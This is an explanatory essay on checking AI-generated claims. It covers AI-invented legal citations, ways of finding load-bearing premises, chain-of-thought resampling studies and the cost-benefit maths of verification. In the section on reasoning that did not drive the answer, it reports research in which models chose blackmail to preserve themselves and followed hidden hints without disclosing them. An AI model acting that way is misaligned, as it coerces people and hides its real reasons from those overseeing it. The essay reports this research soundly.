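Language models sometimes invent the court cases they cite in support of a legal argument. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute or so, so a lawyer can check every citation in a brief. Quotations are nearly as easy to check, because the lawyer can search for the words in the decision. Checking whether the decision supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it. For a brief that cites 30 cases, the lookups might take half an hour. If reading the relevant parts of each decision took 40 minutes, that would add 20 hours.

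The difference mattered in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants complained that the other side's brief quoted words that the cited decisions did not contain and made up points of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and not checking the citations, and filed a new version. It dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so a search for invented quotations would have found nothing wrong with it.

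Courts have begun to make the duty to verify explicit. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (November 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct after the court discovered AI-invented authorities in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

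When lawyers don't check their citations, their opponents may have to. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

It seems reasonable to require lawyers to confirm that every case they cite exists, since looking up a case takes little effort. Courts could run this check automatically on each filing. Requiring them to confirm that every case supports the argument is also reasonable, but much harder to enforce. A lawyer who is short of time may skim the decisions, much as users of coding agents click through permission prompts.

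### Claims that resist cheap checks

Software could check some of the claims in the hospital's report. A spreadsheet can confirm that the new supplier's prices add up to the stated total. If the regulator publishes a register of licences, a program can look up the supplier in it. The reviewer can then save the five strong checks for claims that need them, but must still decide whether each of those checks is worth doing.

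Forecasts are harder to check. The report might include a forecast that the new supplier will deliver on time next winter, but the hospital has to decide before then. The reviewer can check the supplier's past deliveries, but these only make the forecast more or less likely. Over many forecasts, the hospital could learn how often the AI system is right, but it would still not know whether this forecast is right.

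Causal claims are hard to check for a different reason. Suppose the report says that the current supplier's late deliveries caused last year's cancelled operations. The hospital's records can confirm the late deliveries and the cancellations, but not what would have happened if the deliveries had been on time. A comparison with other hospitals would help, but someone would have to judge whether those hospitals were similar enough. Two AIs debating the claim might break it into smaller ones, but some of those would probably need the same kind of judgement.

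These difficulties remain even with a formal proof, which can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises. It can show that the hospital will save $20,000 if it buys 10,000 boxes and saves $2 on each, but the number of boxes the hospital will need is still a forecast.

The hospital also can't find out by checking claims whether it asked the right question. It asked whether to change its drug supplier. If drugs run short because its own pharmacy orders them too late, every claim in the report could be true, and the hospital would still run short with the new supplier.

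## When is a claim load-bearing?

In the hospital example, the recommendation depends on ten of the 40 claims. A real reviewer would have to work out which ten.

James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method for finding the assumptions that matter most in a plan. RAND, an American research institute, first developed it for the US Army. Planners list the plan's assumptions and identify which are load-bearing, meaning that the plan's success rests most heavily on them, and which are vulnerable, meaning that future events could plausibly overturn them. The assumptions to watch are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

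Dewar's example is a plan for a Friday dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the other person is free that day is load-bearing. It could also be very vulnerable if this is a first date, but it is probably safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday.

In an earlier RAND report with the same title, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) used "important" instead of "load-bearing". They called an assumption important if its negation would significantly change what an organisation does or plans to do. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a lot of money and effort on preparing for this. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption is not important in this sense. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective is important,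 because the plan would be in serious trouble without them. Similarly, the hospital's report could include a page on the supplier's new factory even if the recommendation didn't depend on any of it.

Dewar's assumptions are about the future, and a vulnerable one might fail later. Many of the hospital's claims are about the present, so the closest equivalent to a vulnerable assumption is a suspect claim, which may already be wrong.

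How big a change must be to count as significant is a matter of judgement. Dewar and colleagues suggest raising the threshold if the list of assumptions gets too long, but they would rather start with too many than too few.

### The same address, two shipments

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give sharper definitions. They study AI agents that store facts in one session and act on them in a later one. For any action the agent is considering, they define three sets of stored claims, each inside the last:

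- Relevant claims are related in meaning to the task. A search of the agent's memory returns these.
- Action-supporting claims are the ones that the action needs in order to be possible, correct and permitted.
- Critical claims are those where an error would materially change the loss from taking the action.

They argue that checking effort should go to the critical claims.

Suppose an agent has stored a shipping address that the user provided 60 days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address since, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. The agent should confirm the address before sending something valuable, but not before sending routine printed documents, because checking would be more trouble than sending them to the wrong place.

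Everything about the stored address is the same in both cases, so a score based on the claim alone would be the same for both shipments. Whether the address is critical depends on the claim together with the action and the consequences of an error. Similarly, the claim that the hospital's new supplier can deliver overnight matters a lot if the hospital keeps two days' stock, and hardly at all if it keeps three months'.

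The action also determines which claims are relevant. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent stored claims about mobile service, Wi-Fi, low-battery mode and a contact's number. Sending a text message depends on the claims about the number and mobile service, while changing the Wi-Fi setting depends on those about Wi-Fi and low-battery mode.

Their formal definition counts a claim as critical if replacing its stated value with the true value changes the loss. Taken literally, this means a correct claim is never critical, because replacing it changes nothing, and the agent would have to check a claim to find out whether it was critical. A reviewer instead needs to ask whether the loss would change if the claim were false, which they can answer before checking anything.

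### Flipping one claim at a time

Wang and colleagues find out what an action depends on by experimenting in a simulator:

1. They fix the action and start from a situation in which everything it needs is true.
2. They make one claim false and leave the rest alone.
3. They carry out the action. If the outcome changes, the action depends directly on that claim.
4. They do the same for each of the other claims.
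5. Where neither of two claims changed the outcome alone, they make both false together.

The agent doesn't get to choose a different action after a flip, because the test is about whether this particular action is safe.

The hospital's reviewer has no simulator but can run the same test on paper. They assume that one claim is false, hold the others fixed, and ask whether they would still approve the switch and whether it would cost much more. Suppose the report includes these three claims:

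- A: The new supplier has a licence for the drugs.
- B: Its northern depot can deliver overnight.
- C: Its southern depot can deliver overnight.

The hospital needs a licensed supplier and overnight delivery from at least one depot, so the recommendation holds if A is true and at least one of B and C is true.

| Claims assumed false | Does the recommendation hold? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | No |
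| B | Yes |
| C | Yes |
| B and C | No |

The recommendation fails if A is false. It still holds if only B or only C is false, but not if both are, which Wang and colleagues call a joint dependency. A reviewer who tested the claims only one at a time would treat B and C as background, and might approve a supplier that can't deliver overnight at all.

The reviewer may not need to check both depots. If A and B are true, the recommendation holds whether or not C is true. If B is false, C becomes load-bearing on its own and needs a check too, so it makes sense to repeat the test after each result.

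Testing claims in pairs doesn't catch everything. If the supplier had a third depot that could also deliver overnight, the reviewer would have to treat all three claims as false at once to see the problem. Forty claims make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, which is too many to go through by hand. It is probably easier to list the ways the switch could go wrong, such as no overnight delivery, and find the claims that rule each one out.

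Numbers need more thought because they can be wrong by a little or a lot. Suppose the report lists the new supplier's price as $8 a box, the current supplier's as $10, and the hospital's yearly order as 10,000 boxes. If the new supplier's real price is $9, the hospital should still switch, but it will save $10,000 a year instead of $20,000. If the real price is $11, it should keep its current supplier. The reviewer can work out how large an error would change the decision, here more than $2 a box, and then decide whether a smaller error would cost enough to matter.

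Holding everything else fixed can also be unrealistic. In Wang and colleagues' simulated phone, switching on low-battery mode can change several services at once, so they left it out of single-change test cases when it would do so. In the hospital example, if the new supplier turned out to have no licence, its delivery record would be in doubt too.

### Mapping the argument

To run these tests, a reviewer has to know how the claims depend on each other. Reading a long report closely enough to learn this uses up the time the reviewer wanted to save, though software can do some of the work.

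The simplest approach is to have a language model identify the load-bearing claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for picking out a report's few load-bearing conclusions, typically three to seven, using the original question. Including the question is sensible because a claim can be load-bearing for one question and irrelevant to another. But the prompt covers only conclusions. For the hospital, the model might return "the new supplier is cheaper and can deliver overnight", and someone would still have to trace that back to the price list and the depots.

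An argument graph shows these links by drawing each claim as a point, with an arrow to every claim that depends on it. *Plato's Cave*, by Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, describes a system that draws such graphs for research papers. A language model picks out up to 16 short excerpts, gives each a role such as hypothesis, method or evidence, and links them. AI agents then search the web and score each excerpt on qualities such as the credibility of its sources. A low score lowers the scores of everything that depends on that excerpt, so a conclusion with weak support scores lower. The system also gives higher scores to papers with several separate lines of support, and lower scores to those where removing a few links would cut the conclusion off from its support.

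Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tried the system on 104 papers that already had a rough rating of good, neutral or bad. Given one good paper and one bad one, it would score the good one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tuned the system on the same 104 papers, so the figure is probably too high. The system also rates whole papers, so the figure doesn't measure whether the arrows are right. The median paper took 65 minutes to process, at about $0.15 in fees.

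Simple arrows also don't distinguish essential claims from interchangeable ones, a distinction the flip test needs. A, B and C would each have an arrow to the hospital's recommendation, even though A is essential and only one of B and C needs to be true. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues combine the scores of several supporting claims using an average or a form of minimum. A minimum suits claims that must all be true. But if B is false and C is true, it would lower the recommendation's score even though the hospital would still get its deliveries.

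Some sentences are also hard to check because they build on earlier ones and have no citation of their own. If a report says "Switching would therefore save $20,000", the source for the price might be two pages back. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI-written research reports, uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each sentence depends on. It then checks the sentence against the sources cited in those earlier sentences as well as any of its own.

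Han and colleagues compared the claims their system extracted with 728 that human experts had identified. Their best set-up found 93% of the claims that need outside evidence. That is a good result for finding claims, but it doesn't show how often the model traced a sentence to the right place.

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether software can find load-bearing claims, because their simulator shows what each action depends on. They combine a language model with fixed rules about what each tool requires. This combination found 92% to 96% of the critical premises when the tools, subject areas or wording were unfamiliar. But an action like sending a message has few premises, and those behind the hospital's decision would probably be harder to find.

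### Rerunning a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. One way to find out which sentences matter is to run the model again from different points. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a fairly small model and ten hard maths problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it, and picked out the runs in which it wrote something with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers in those runs with the answers when the model had written the original sentence, S:

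importance of S = D_KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if S makes no difference to the answers. If there are two possible answers and S raises the chance of one from 30% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.58 (using natural logarithms).

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially heading for an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of getting the right answer rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses this sentence's effect because the model hasn't yet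 done the calculation that leads to 19.

Bogdan and colleagues found that, across 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step steered the model more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. This suggests checking the choice of method before the arithmetic. But what steered the model can differ from what the answer needs. A calculation can be essential and still score low because the plan had already made it almost inevitable, and a mistake in it would still make the answer wrong.

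The method is also expensive. The average solution had 144 sentences, so testing every one would take about 14,400 reruns.

Deleting a sentence doesn't always get rid of the idea, because the model may write it again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore reran the model until the idea stayed out, and measured the effect only in those runs. In a scenario where AI models sometimes resort to blackmail, planning sentences stood out under this measure, whereas all types of sentence looked about equally important under a simpler one that let the idea return. The two depots pose a similar problem, since removing one does nothing as long as the other is still there.

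### Reasons that did not drive the answer

In the blackmail scenario, the models often gave self-preservation as a reason, in sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Keeping such sentences out had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, about the same as moving a 50% chance to about 53%. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements were mostly rationalisations, and that the decision came from noticing the leverage and making a plan.

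Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a flip test inside two small models. Each problem required two to six lookups, each using the result of the one before. When a model wrote down a result, they replaced its internal activity at those words with activity from a run where the result was different. If the model was relying on what it had written, its final answer should change to a specific alternative that they knew in advance.

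That happened 76.9% of the time in the larger model and 54.8% in the smaller. The smaller model's rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones, so much of its written reasoning on the hardest problems may not have affected its answers. Editing the text is the more common test, and it gave a higher figure for the larger model, 88.2%. On matched cases, the two tests differed by 11.4 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating results from text editing as upper bounds. Their models were tiny by current standards and the lookups were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to the systems people use now.

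This may matter less for the hospital than it seems to. If the new supplier has no licence, the hospital shouldn't switch, whatever led the AI system to recommend switching. The reviewer can run the flip test on the argument as written, without knowing how the system arrived at it.

But a hidden influence can also affect which claims end up in the report. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they gave the same model longer and longer portions of that reasoning, without the hint. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, and that word often signals a change of mind.

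If something in the hospital's request biased the AI system towards switching, the report's selection of claims could be slanted even if every claim were true. Taking the claims one at a time and asking whether the conclusion would change if that claim were false wouldn't reveal the slant.

### Premises nobody wrote down

The flip test works only on claims on the list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a premise nobody proposed, though it can discard one that turns out not to matter.

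The unstated premises may be the ones that matter most. When Dewar and colleagues examined an Army plan, they and its developers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. One example doesn't prove the point, but planners would plausibly have already thought about the assumptions they wrote down.

The hospital's report might depend on the hospital's own software being able to send orders to the new supplier, yet never mention it. Dewar and colleagues suggest finding premises like this by asking, for each choice in a plan, what would have to be true for it to be the right one. For example, a recommendation to buy six months' stock at once is right only if the drugs keep that long and the hospital has room to store them.

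It also helps to show the list to someone new. Dewar recommends presenting it as all the load-bearing assumptions "we could think of", which encourages a newcomer to point out an obvious omission. Dewar reports that the method typically uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue, and the head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out. The market turned before the company had fully prepared for a downturn. These examples come from Dewar, who developed the method and concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises it has prevented.

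### Several claims from one source

Claims B and C both give a reason to expect overnight delivery, but if both come from the supplier's brochure, one mistake or exaggeration there could make both false. The brochure's accuracy is then also a load-bearing claim, and the reviewer should add it to the list. A graph that shows only the links between claims would leave out this shared source and make the recommendation look safer than it is.

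Shared sources can also save effort, because one check may settle several claims. Han and colleagues found that checking claims in groups of 20 reduced the cost from 8.3 cents to 1.5 cents a claim. Accuracy hardly changed, with a score combining misses and false alarms at 0.90 compared with 0.91. For the hospital, though, comparing claims with the brochure would show only that the report had copied it correctly. Calling a hospital that already uses both depots would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the supplier's word.

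### Claims that people use again

A claim that doesn't matter today may matter later. The year the supplier was founded is background in this report, so the reviewer reasonably leaves it unchecked. Suppose the report goes into the hospital's files, and a year later the hospital decides to offer long contracts only to suppliers with at least ten years in business. The founding year now affects whether this supplier is eligible for a long contract. Someone who finds it in an approved report may assume the reviewer checked it.

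Dewar describes the same thing happening in organisations. A plan succeeds, its original assumptions become part of standard procedures, and eventually nobody thinks to question them. The remedy is to revisit the assumptions even while the plan is working.

For AI agents with long memories, this could happen many times a day, since a fact stored during one task can become a premise of an unrelated one. The agents that Wang and colleagues study record when they stored each claim, where it came from and how confident they were in it. For each action, they work out again which claims are critical. The hospital could similarly mark which of the 40 claims the reviewer checked and for what decision, so that whoever uses the founding year next can see that nobody has confirmed it.

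## When is a check worth its cost?

The hospital's reviewer has ten load-bearing claims and time for five strong checks. Some of the ten may not be worth checking even if there were time, because they are almost certainly true or because the check would take more effort than catching an error could justify.

A simple rule compares the cost of a check with what it should save on average:

check the claim if p × L > c.

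A check is worth its cost when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss the reviewer would avoid by finding out, and c is the cost of the check. If a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check costs $5, the check is worth doing when it could avoid a loss of more than $50. Suspect claims have a high p, and load-bearing claims have a high L. Because the rule multiplies the two, a claim that is very likely to be wrong doesn't need a check if nothing depends on it.

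The rule assumes that the check is always right and that the reviewer will act on the result. If either assumption is false, following the rule can lead to checks that aren't worth doing.

### Checks that can't change the decision

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to calculate what information is worth. In his example, a construction company bidding for a contract could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay is its expected profit if it can set its bid after hearing from the spy, minus its expected profit from its best bid without the spy. If it would bid the same amount whatever the spy reported, the information is worth nothing.

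Suppose an AI agent that buys drugs for a hospital is about to order one using a product code it stored last year. There is a 10% chance the code is wrong. The agent can check the code for $5, and the check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the code is right or wrong. If the agent doesn't place the order, a staff member has to buy the drug another way, which costs $50.

In 100 orders like this, 90 codes are right and 10 are wrong. The check would confirm 82 codes, one of them wrong, and reject 18, nine of them wrong. A confirmed code therefore has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, and a rejected one has a 50% chance.

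If a wrong order costs $80, the expected loss from ordering without a check is $8. That is less than $50, so the agent should order. If the check rejected the code, the expected loss would rise to $40, which is still less than $50. The agent should order whatever the check finds, so it should skip the $5 check. Applying the simple rule with L as the full $80 gives the wrong answer, because 10% of $80 is $8, which is more than $5.

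A check helps only if the agent does something different after a bad result. Wang and colleagues, who study agents that act on stored facts, point out that software designers could easily make the mistake of scoring a check by how much it should reduce the risk of the planned action. The risks after good and bad results average out to the risk the agent started with. For the $80 order, the expected loss is about $1 after a confirmation and $40 after a rejection, and the average, weighted by how often each happens, is the original $8. Once the cost of checking is included, the score is never positive, so an agent that relied on it would never check anything.

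### Order, check or decline

A check becomes useful when a wrong order would cost more than $100, because the agent would then decline after a rejection. If the agent follows the check's result, 100 orders cost it $500 for the checks, $900 for the 18 orders it declines, and the loss from the one wrong code that gets through. The expected cost per order is therefore

$14 + 0.01 × loss.

Ordering without a check costs 0.1 × loss on average, and declining costs $50. The agent should choose whichever is lowest.

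| Loss from a wrong order | Order without checking | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $8 | $13 | $50 | Order |
| $200 | $20 | $16 | $50 | Check |
| $500 | $50 | $19 | $50 | Check |
| $2,000 | $200 | $34 | $50 | Check |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $55 | $50 | Decline |

Checking has an expected cost of $14 plus 1% of the loss from a wrong order, compared with 10% of that loss for ordering without checking and $50 for declining. Checking is therefore cheaper than ordering unchecked when the loss is above about $156 (14 ÷ 0.09), and cheaper than declining when the loss is below $3,600 (36 ÷ 0.01). The agent should order without checking if the loss is below about $156, check if it is between $156 and $3,600, and decline without checking if it is higher.

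The check isn't worth its cost when the stakes are highest. At $10,000, the agent would decline even if the check confirmed the code, because ordering would still carry an expected loss of about $122. Between $3,600 and $4,100, the agent would order after a confirmation, but the gain is less than the cost of the check.

Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for one claim and one imperfect check. As the loss rises, the best choice moves from proceeding to checking to declining, but if the check costs too much, checking is never the best choice. In this example, the cutoff is $36, the most the check can save, which it does when the loss is $500.

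Both limits are lower for a more suspect claim. If the chance of a wrong code were 30% instead of 10%, the agent should check when the loss is between about $81 and $933. The upper limit falls because a confirmation from the same check would be less reassuring.

### How good does the check have to be?

With a perfect check, the agent would confirm 90 codes out of 100 and reject the 10 wrong ones. The expected cost per order would be $10, whatever the size of the loss, because no wrong code would get through: $5 for the check and $5 for the orders it declines. Checking would then beat ordering without checking whenever the loss was above $100. It would also beat declining at any size of loss, as long as the check cost less than $45.

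The upper limit rises a lot even if the check is only close to perfect. If the check were right 99% of the time, the limit would be $39,600 instead of $3,600.

A person who treats a fallible check as final can lose a lot when the stakes are high. For the $10,000 order, an agent that ordered whenever a check confirmed the code would lose $114 per order on average, more than twice the cost of declining.

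A weak check can also be worthless even if it's free. At a loss of $200, the agent will decline only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the code is wrong. A check that is right less than 75% of the time can't raise that chance from 10% to 25%, so it can't change the decision. This is another reason not to stretch the effort of five strong checks across 40 claims, since each check may then be too weak to change the reviewer's mind.

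When stronger and weaker checks are available, the question is whether the stronger one is worth the extra cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for chains of agents in which each agent works from the output of the one before. The stronger check is worth it if

extra cost ≤ loss × (1 − g) × μ × extra share of errors caught,

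where μ is the chance that the input is wrong and g is the chance that the agent makes a new mistake of its own. Suppose an error costs $1,000, 10% of inputs are wrong, and the agent makes its own mistake 20% of the time. A check that catches 90% of wrong inputs instead of 50% is then worth up to $32 more. If the agent made its own mistakes 80% of the time, the better check would be worth only $8 more, because most of the outputs it protected would go wrong anyway.

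The rule holds μ fixed, but in a long chain, better checks also make later inputs more reliable. If each agent adds an error 5% of the time and the checks catch half of the inherited errors, about 9.5% of outputs are wrong in the long run. Raising the catch rate to 90% lowers that share to 5.9% after one step and eventually to 5.5%. A manager who looked only at the next step would slightly undervalue the better check.

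### A test on a simulated phone

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a gate that controls whether an agent may go ahead with an action. They tested it in ToolSandbox, the simulated phone they also used for their flip tests. In many of the 640 test cases, they changed the phone so that the agent's stored facts were out of date. Some of the checks were unreliable, contradictory or out of service. They ran every case three times and left out 40 in which the agent had proposed the wrong action to begin with.

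The adaptive policy picks the check with the highest expected gain, updates its estimates after each result, and stops when no further check is worth running. A static policy has the same information but doesn't change its choice of checks as results come in.

| Policy | Average cost of checks | Cases with a harmful approval | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 66.7% | 100% |
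| Always verify | 1.976 | 23.7% | 62.7% |
| Static | 1.843 | 0% | 38.8% |
| Adaptive | 1.219 | 0% | 44.2% |

The adaptive policy spent 38% less on checks than always verifying and 34% less than the static policy. It also let slightly more actions go ahead than the static policy did.

The always-verify policy still let through more than a third of the harmful actions. It kept running the cheapest available check until no suitable ones were left within its budget. It declined to act if any premise remained unchecked or unknown, and otherwise went ahead regardless of the remaining risk. Some of the checks were right only 70% of the time. If a claim is as likely to be false as true and such a check confirms it, there is still a 30% chance that it is false. The adaptive policy approves an action only if the remaining risk is low enough. A policy that ran every check and then applied the same test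 would presumably have let less harm through, so the result is stronger evidence against acting on checks uncritically than against checking everything.

The two safe policies allowed an action in fewer than half of the cases, but two thirds of the agent's first proposals were harmful, and both policies approved all of the safe ones. The rest of their approvals came after the agent had revised its plan. With the adaptive policy, the agent finished without an approved action in another 31.8% of cases, for example because it found that the task was already done, and the gate declined in the remaining 24.0%.

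The adaptive policy looked weaker in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where Wang and colleagues tested only the part of the gate that chooses checks and decides when to stop. It cost 21% less than the static policy, but it approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and blocked 29% of the safe ones. Agents completed 28.0% of tasks with the adaptive policy, compared with 35.5% when every action went ahead. Always verifying cost more than twice as much as the adaptive policy, blocked 45% of the safe actions, and cut the completion rate to 11.0%, although its rate of harmful approvals was a little lower at 6.3%. The test had only 100 tasks, so the gap between the adaptive and static policies could be noise.

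The zero for harmful approvals on the phone also covers only the kinds of harm the simulator records, and it leaves out cases where the agent misunderstood its instructions. With those included, 7.0% of runs ended in harm. Checking whether a phone number is current doesn't help if the user wanted to message someone else.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and evidence the same. The adaptive policy ran checks in 0% of cases when the loss was low, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was high. At the high level, it approved no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss approved them in 64.2% of cases. But at the medium level, both versions approved harmful actions in 64.2% of cases. A policy like this allows harm when the estimated loss is smaller than the loss from preventing it, so whoever sets the losses also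 decides how much harm to accept.

The probabilities matter as much as the losses. When the gate used the models' raw confidence instead of estimates fitted to past errors, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.8% of cases.

A strong check can make a correct answer worse. *BudgetVerify* (2026) tested a system that chooses between three levels of checking for AI answers to financial questions. With six models, the system could come close to the accuracy of always using the strongest level while spending less. In some settings it matched or beat that accuracy, possibly because the strongest check sometimes revised answers that were already correct.

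### Spending a fixed budget on many claims

So far, the agent could run any check that was worthwhile on its own. The hospital's reviewer has limited time, so a check has to be worth more than the other checks it would displace. The natural approach is to rank the checks by expected gain per minute and start at the top.

Suppose the reviewer has five hours and the checks are reliable enough to treat as final. These are invented figures for six of the possible checks:

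| Claim to check | Chance it is wrong | Loss avoided if wrong | Expected gain | Hours | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 2% | $30,000 | $600 | 0.5 | $1,200 |
| Prices | 8% | $10,000 | $800 | 1 | $800 |
| Overnight delivery | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | 2 | $500 |
| Delivery record | 5% | $12,000 | $600 | 1.5 | $400 |
| Factory quality | 3% | $50,000 | $1,500 | 5 | $300 |
| Year founded | 20% | $0 | $0 | 0.25 | $0 |

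The first four checks take exactly five hours and gain $3,000. Choosing by stakes alone would put all five hours into the factory and gain half as much. Choosing by chance of error alone would start with the founding year, which gains nothing. The licence comes first, although it is the claim least likely to be wrong, because a lot depends on it and checking it takes only a half-hour phone call to the regulator.

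The cut-off falls between $400 and $300 an hour. It works as a price for the reviewer's time, which economists call a shadow price. At about $350 an hour, a new two-hour check belongs on the list only if it gains more than $700. The hospital can also use this price to tell whether the budget is too small. If it could hire another qualified reviewer for $100 an hour, the factory visit would cost $500 and gain $1,500, so the hospital should pay for it.

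The ranking is only approximate when each check takes a large share of the available time. With four and a half hours, the reviewer would finish the first three checks and have an hour left, too little for the fourth.

*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) defines the budget as a fixed share of what it would take to check everything, and compares policies by their hit rate, the share of checks that find an error. It warns that the hit rate can favour policies that leave much of the budget unspent. A reviewer who made one check and found an error would score 100%. The hit rate also doesn't account for the stakes, so by that measure the founding year would be the best claim in the table to check.

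Another approach is to approve as many items as possible within a fixed budget. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, using one AI answer to each of 100 school maths questions. They used three checks, each needing more compute than the last. The first looked for a readable final answer, the second had a model solve the problem again, and the third had it solve the problem five times and took the majority answer. Each check could give different results on different runs, so the system repeated it until the evidence was strong enough. The system approved an answer only if it passed all three checks.

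Spreading a small checking budget evenly certified almost no answers, because most ended up with some evidence in their favour but not enough. Xue and colleagues did better with a method that finds the answers needing the fewest runs of the check and finishes those first. An answer needs many more runs when its pass rate is close to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50%, an answer that passes 60% of the time needs about 16 times as many runs as one that passes 90% of the time, because the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

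Starting with the claims that are quickest to check makes sense if every claim matters equally, but the hospital's claims differ in importance. A reviewer who tried to confirm as many of them as possible would spend the time on founding dates and addresses.

### When checks depend on each other

The ranking treats the gain from each check as a fixed number. In fact, it can depend on which other checks the reviewer makes.

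Two checks can be worth doing together when neither is worth doing alone. With only one check available, the agent should decline the $10,000 order without running it, since a pass wouldn't be enough to make the order worthwhile. But suppose the agent has a second $5 check, which is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first, and runs it only if the code passes the first. In 1,000 orders, 730 codes would pass both checks, and only one of those would be wrong. The checks would cost $9,100, the declined orders $13,500 and the wrong order $10,000. That averages $32.60 per order, compared with $50 for declining every order without checking. A ranking that scored each check separately would give both a value of zero.

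The same thing happened in ToolSandbox. When Wang and colleagues let their policy look only one check ahead, it allowed 17% of the safe actions in their development cases, and its average cost of checks was only 0.059 because it declined almost everything. When it could also consider pairs of checks, it allowed all of the safe actions, and the average cost rose to 1.213. It approved no harmful actions either way.

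Checks can also duplicate each other. If both of the agent's checks look up the code in the same outdated catalogue, they will make the same mistakes, and the second adds nothing. An agent that assumed they were independent would place the order with a 1.2% chance of losing $10,000. Similarly, checking the hospital's second depot is worth nothing once the reviewer has confirmed the first.

For duplicates like the depots, the reviewer can redo the ranking after each result. Pairs of checks that are useful only together are harder to find, because the reviewer has to think of the combination before making the first check.

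### Which parts of a review need a person?

The value of a check depends on both the chance of an error and its consequences, so choosing claims by only one of these should work badly. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested something close to this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims, and had a language model score all ten. They wanted to know which aspects to ask a person about in order to predict the average score from the paper's reviewers.

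Their rule gives each aspect a value:

value = (relevance)² × remaining uncertainty.

Remaining uncertainty is how much the human scores for that aspect vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict. Relevance is how strongly this unpredicted part is linked to the overall score. A large gap between the AI's scores and the human scores doesn't by itself make a human check useful. If the AI always scored clarity one point too high, the researchers could subtract a point, and asking a person would add nothing.

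Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Predictions based on human judgements of all ten aspects, with no AI, were off by 0.481 points. Combining the AI's scores with human judgements of the three aspects that the rule selected gave an error of 0.475. Results with two other models were within 0.013 points of the 0.481 benchmark.

Selecting by relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing aspects at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Selecting the aspects where the AI and the human seemed most likely to disagree was worse than the rule by 0.08 to 0.14 points when a person judged two aspects. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5-mini alone and the full set of human judgements was about 0.22 points.

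In practice, the rule selected the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. A conference could get the same benefit from a fixed list, but it would need data like these to decide what to put on it.

These results are probably too optimistic. There were no human scores for each aspect, so Tan and colleagues had a language model extract them from the written reviews. The same reviewers had also given the overall scores that the system was meant to predict. When Tan and colleagues took the aspect scores from one reviewer and predicted the other reviewers' scores, judgements on two aspects recovered 86% to 94% of the possible improvement, down from 92% to 96%. They also don't claim that the method saves hours, since a reviewer who judges three aspects still has to read the paper.

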